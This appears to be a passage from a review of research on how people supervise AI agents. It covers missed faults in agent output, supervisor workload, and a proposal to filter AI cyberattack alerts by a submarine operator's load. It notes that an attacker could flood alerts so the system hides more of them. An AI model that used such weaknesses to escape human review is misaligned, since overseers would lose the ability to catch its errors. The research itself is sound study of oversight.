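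The share of silent faults that programmers fixed rose with expertise, from about 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. These percentages are imprecise because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that knowing the subject helps more than being used to the tool.

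The most direct explanation for the missed faults is that participants gathered evidence that could not reveal them. In the 35 tasks where the evidence could reveal the fault, participants recognised it 30 times. Expertise may have helped mainly by suggesting what to test. To check this, researchers could give a random half of the participants a test that exposes the fault. If beginners given the test did nearly as well as experts, their main problem would have been finding the evidence rather than interpreting it.

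The case that mental demands compete is stronger when people watch an agent as it works. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people supervised agents on web pages designed to mislead, for instance by making consent to advertising look compulsory. Supervision helped the agents avoid more of the traps, but it narrowed people's attention and added to their cognitive load. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants ran three agent tasks at once. They got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 to collect recipes and 10 of 12 to compare ticket prices. Nobody did the tasks one at a time for comparison, so the errors could have come from divided attention, hard tasks or a poor display.

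Several other conclusions about agents still rest on inference from human factors research. Dissanayake and colleagues collected workload ratings, but their main results do not relate these ratings to missed faults, and heart and breathing measures did not distinguish the faults people fixed from those they missed. The study also did not test what participants knew about the situation while the agent worked. A researcher could adapt SAGAT and ask participants which files an agent had changed, why, and what it would do next. Doing this with and without other work would test whether reading traces competes with other reading for the same mental resources.

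*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents used in military planning increase an operator's supervisory load and leave less time to intervene. Its review of 240 testing practices left out whether people can supervise such systems, partly because assessing this takes experiments with people.

### Sending fewer reviews to a busy operator

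If overload causes some misses, a system could send people fewer items to review when they are busy. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose this for a submarine sailor who tracks nearby vessels and also checks an AI system's explanations of possible cyberattacks. Their system would estimate the sailor's load from data the submarine already records, without sensors on the body. For example, more than 15 nearby vessels or three manoeuvres within an hour would count as high load.

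The system would combine this estimate with the risk of each alert. It could handle an alert itself, show the sailor the riskiest step in the explanation, ask for a full review or, when communications allow, send the alert ashore. High load would raise the threshold for low-value alerts. A greater chance of attack, for instance while the submarine uses an outside connection, would lower it.

Whether showing only the riskiest alerts helps depends on which alerts are hidden. In an invented example, a busy sailor who gets 20 alerts an hour catches 30% of real attacks. If she got only the five riskiest alerts each hour, she would catch 70% of the attacks among them. Those five must then include at least 43% of all attacks for her to catch as many as before. If the risk scores were no better than chance, they would include only 25%, and she would catch about 18% of all attacks.

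The load estimate could also be wrong. It is a single number for the whole control room, where one sailor may be idle while others are busy, and it doesn't distinguish whether the other work involves looking, listening or talking. Conklin and colleagues also include the number of alerts in their estimate of capacity, even though they warn elsewhere that an attacker could influence that number. An attacker might then flood the display to make the system hide more alerts.

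The researchers recognise that hiding alerts could make sailors complacent. They would keep every hidden explanation for later audit and regularly make sailors review some of them. They have not yet calibrated the rules against how well sailors review alerts, and they call their central claim a hypothesis. To test it, they would need to check whether the submarine's data predict missed attacks better than the AI system's own confidence does. If the data do not, the researchers accept that their proposal amounts to sorting alerts by risk.
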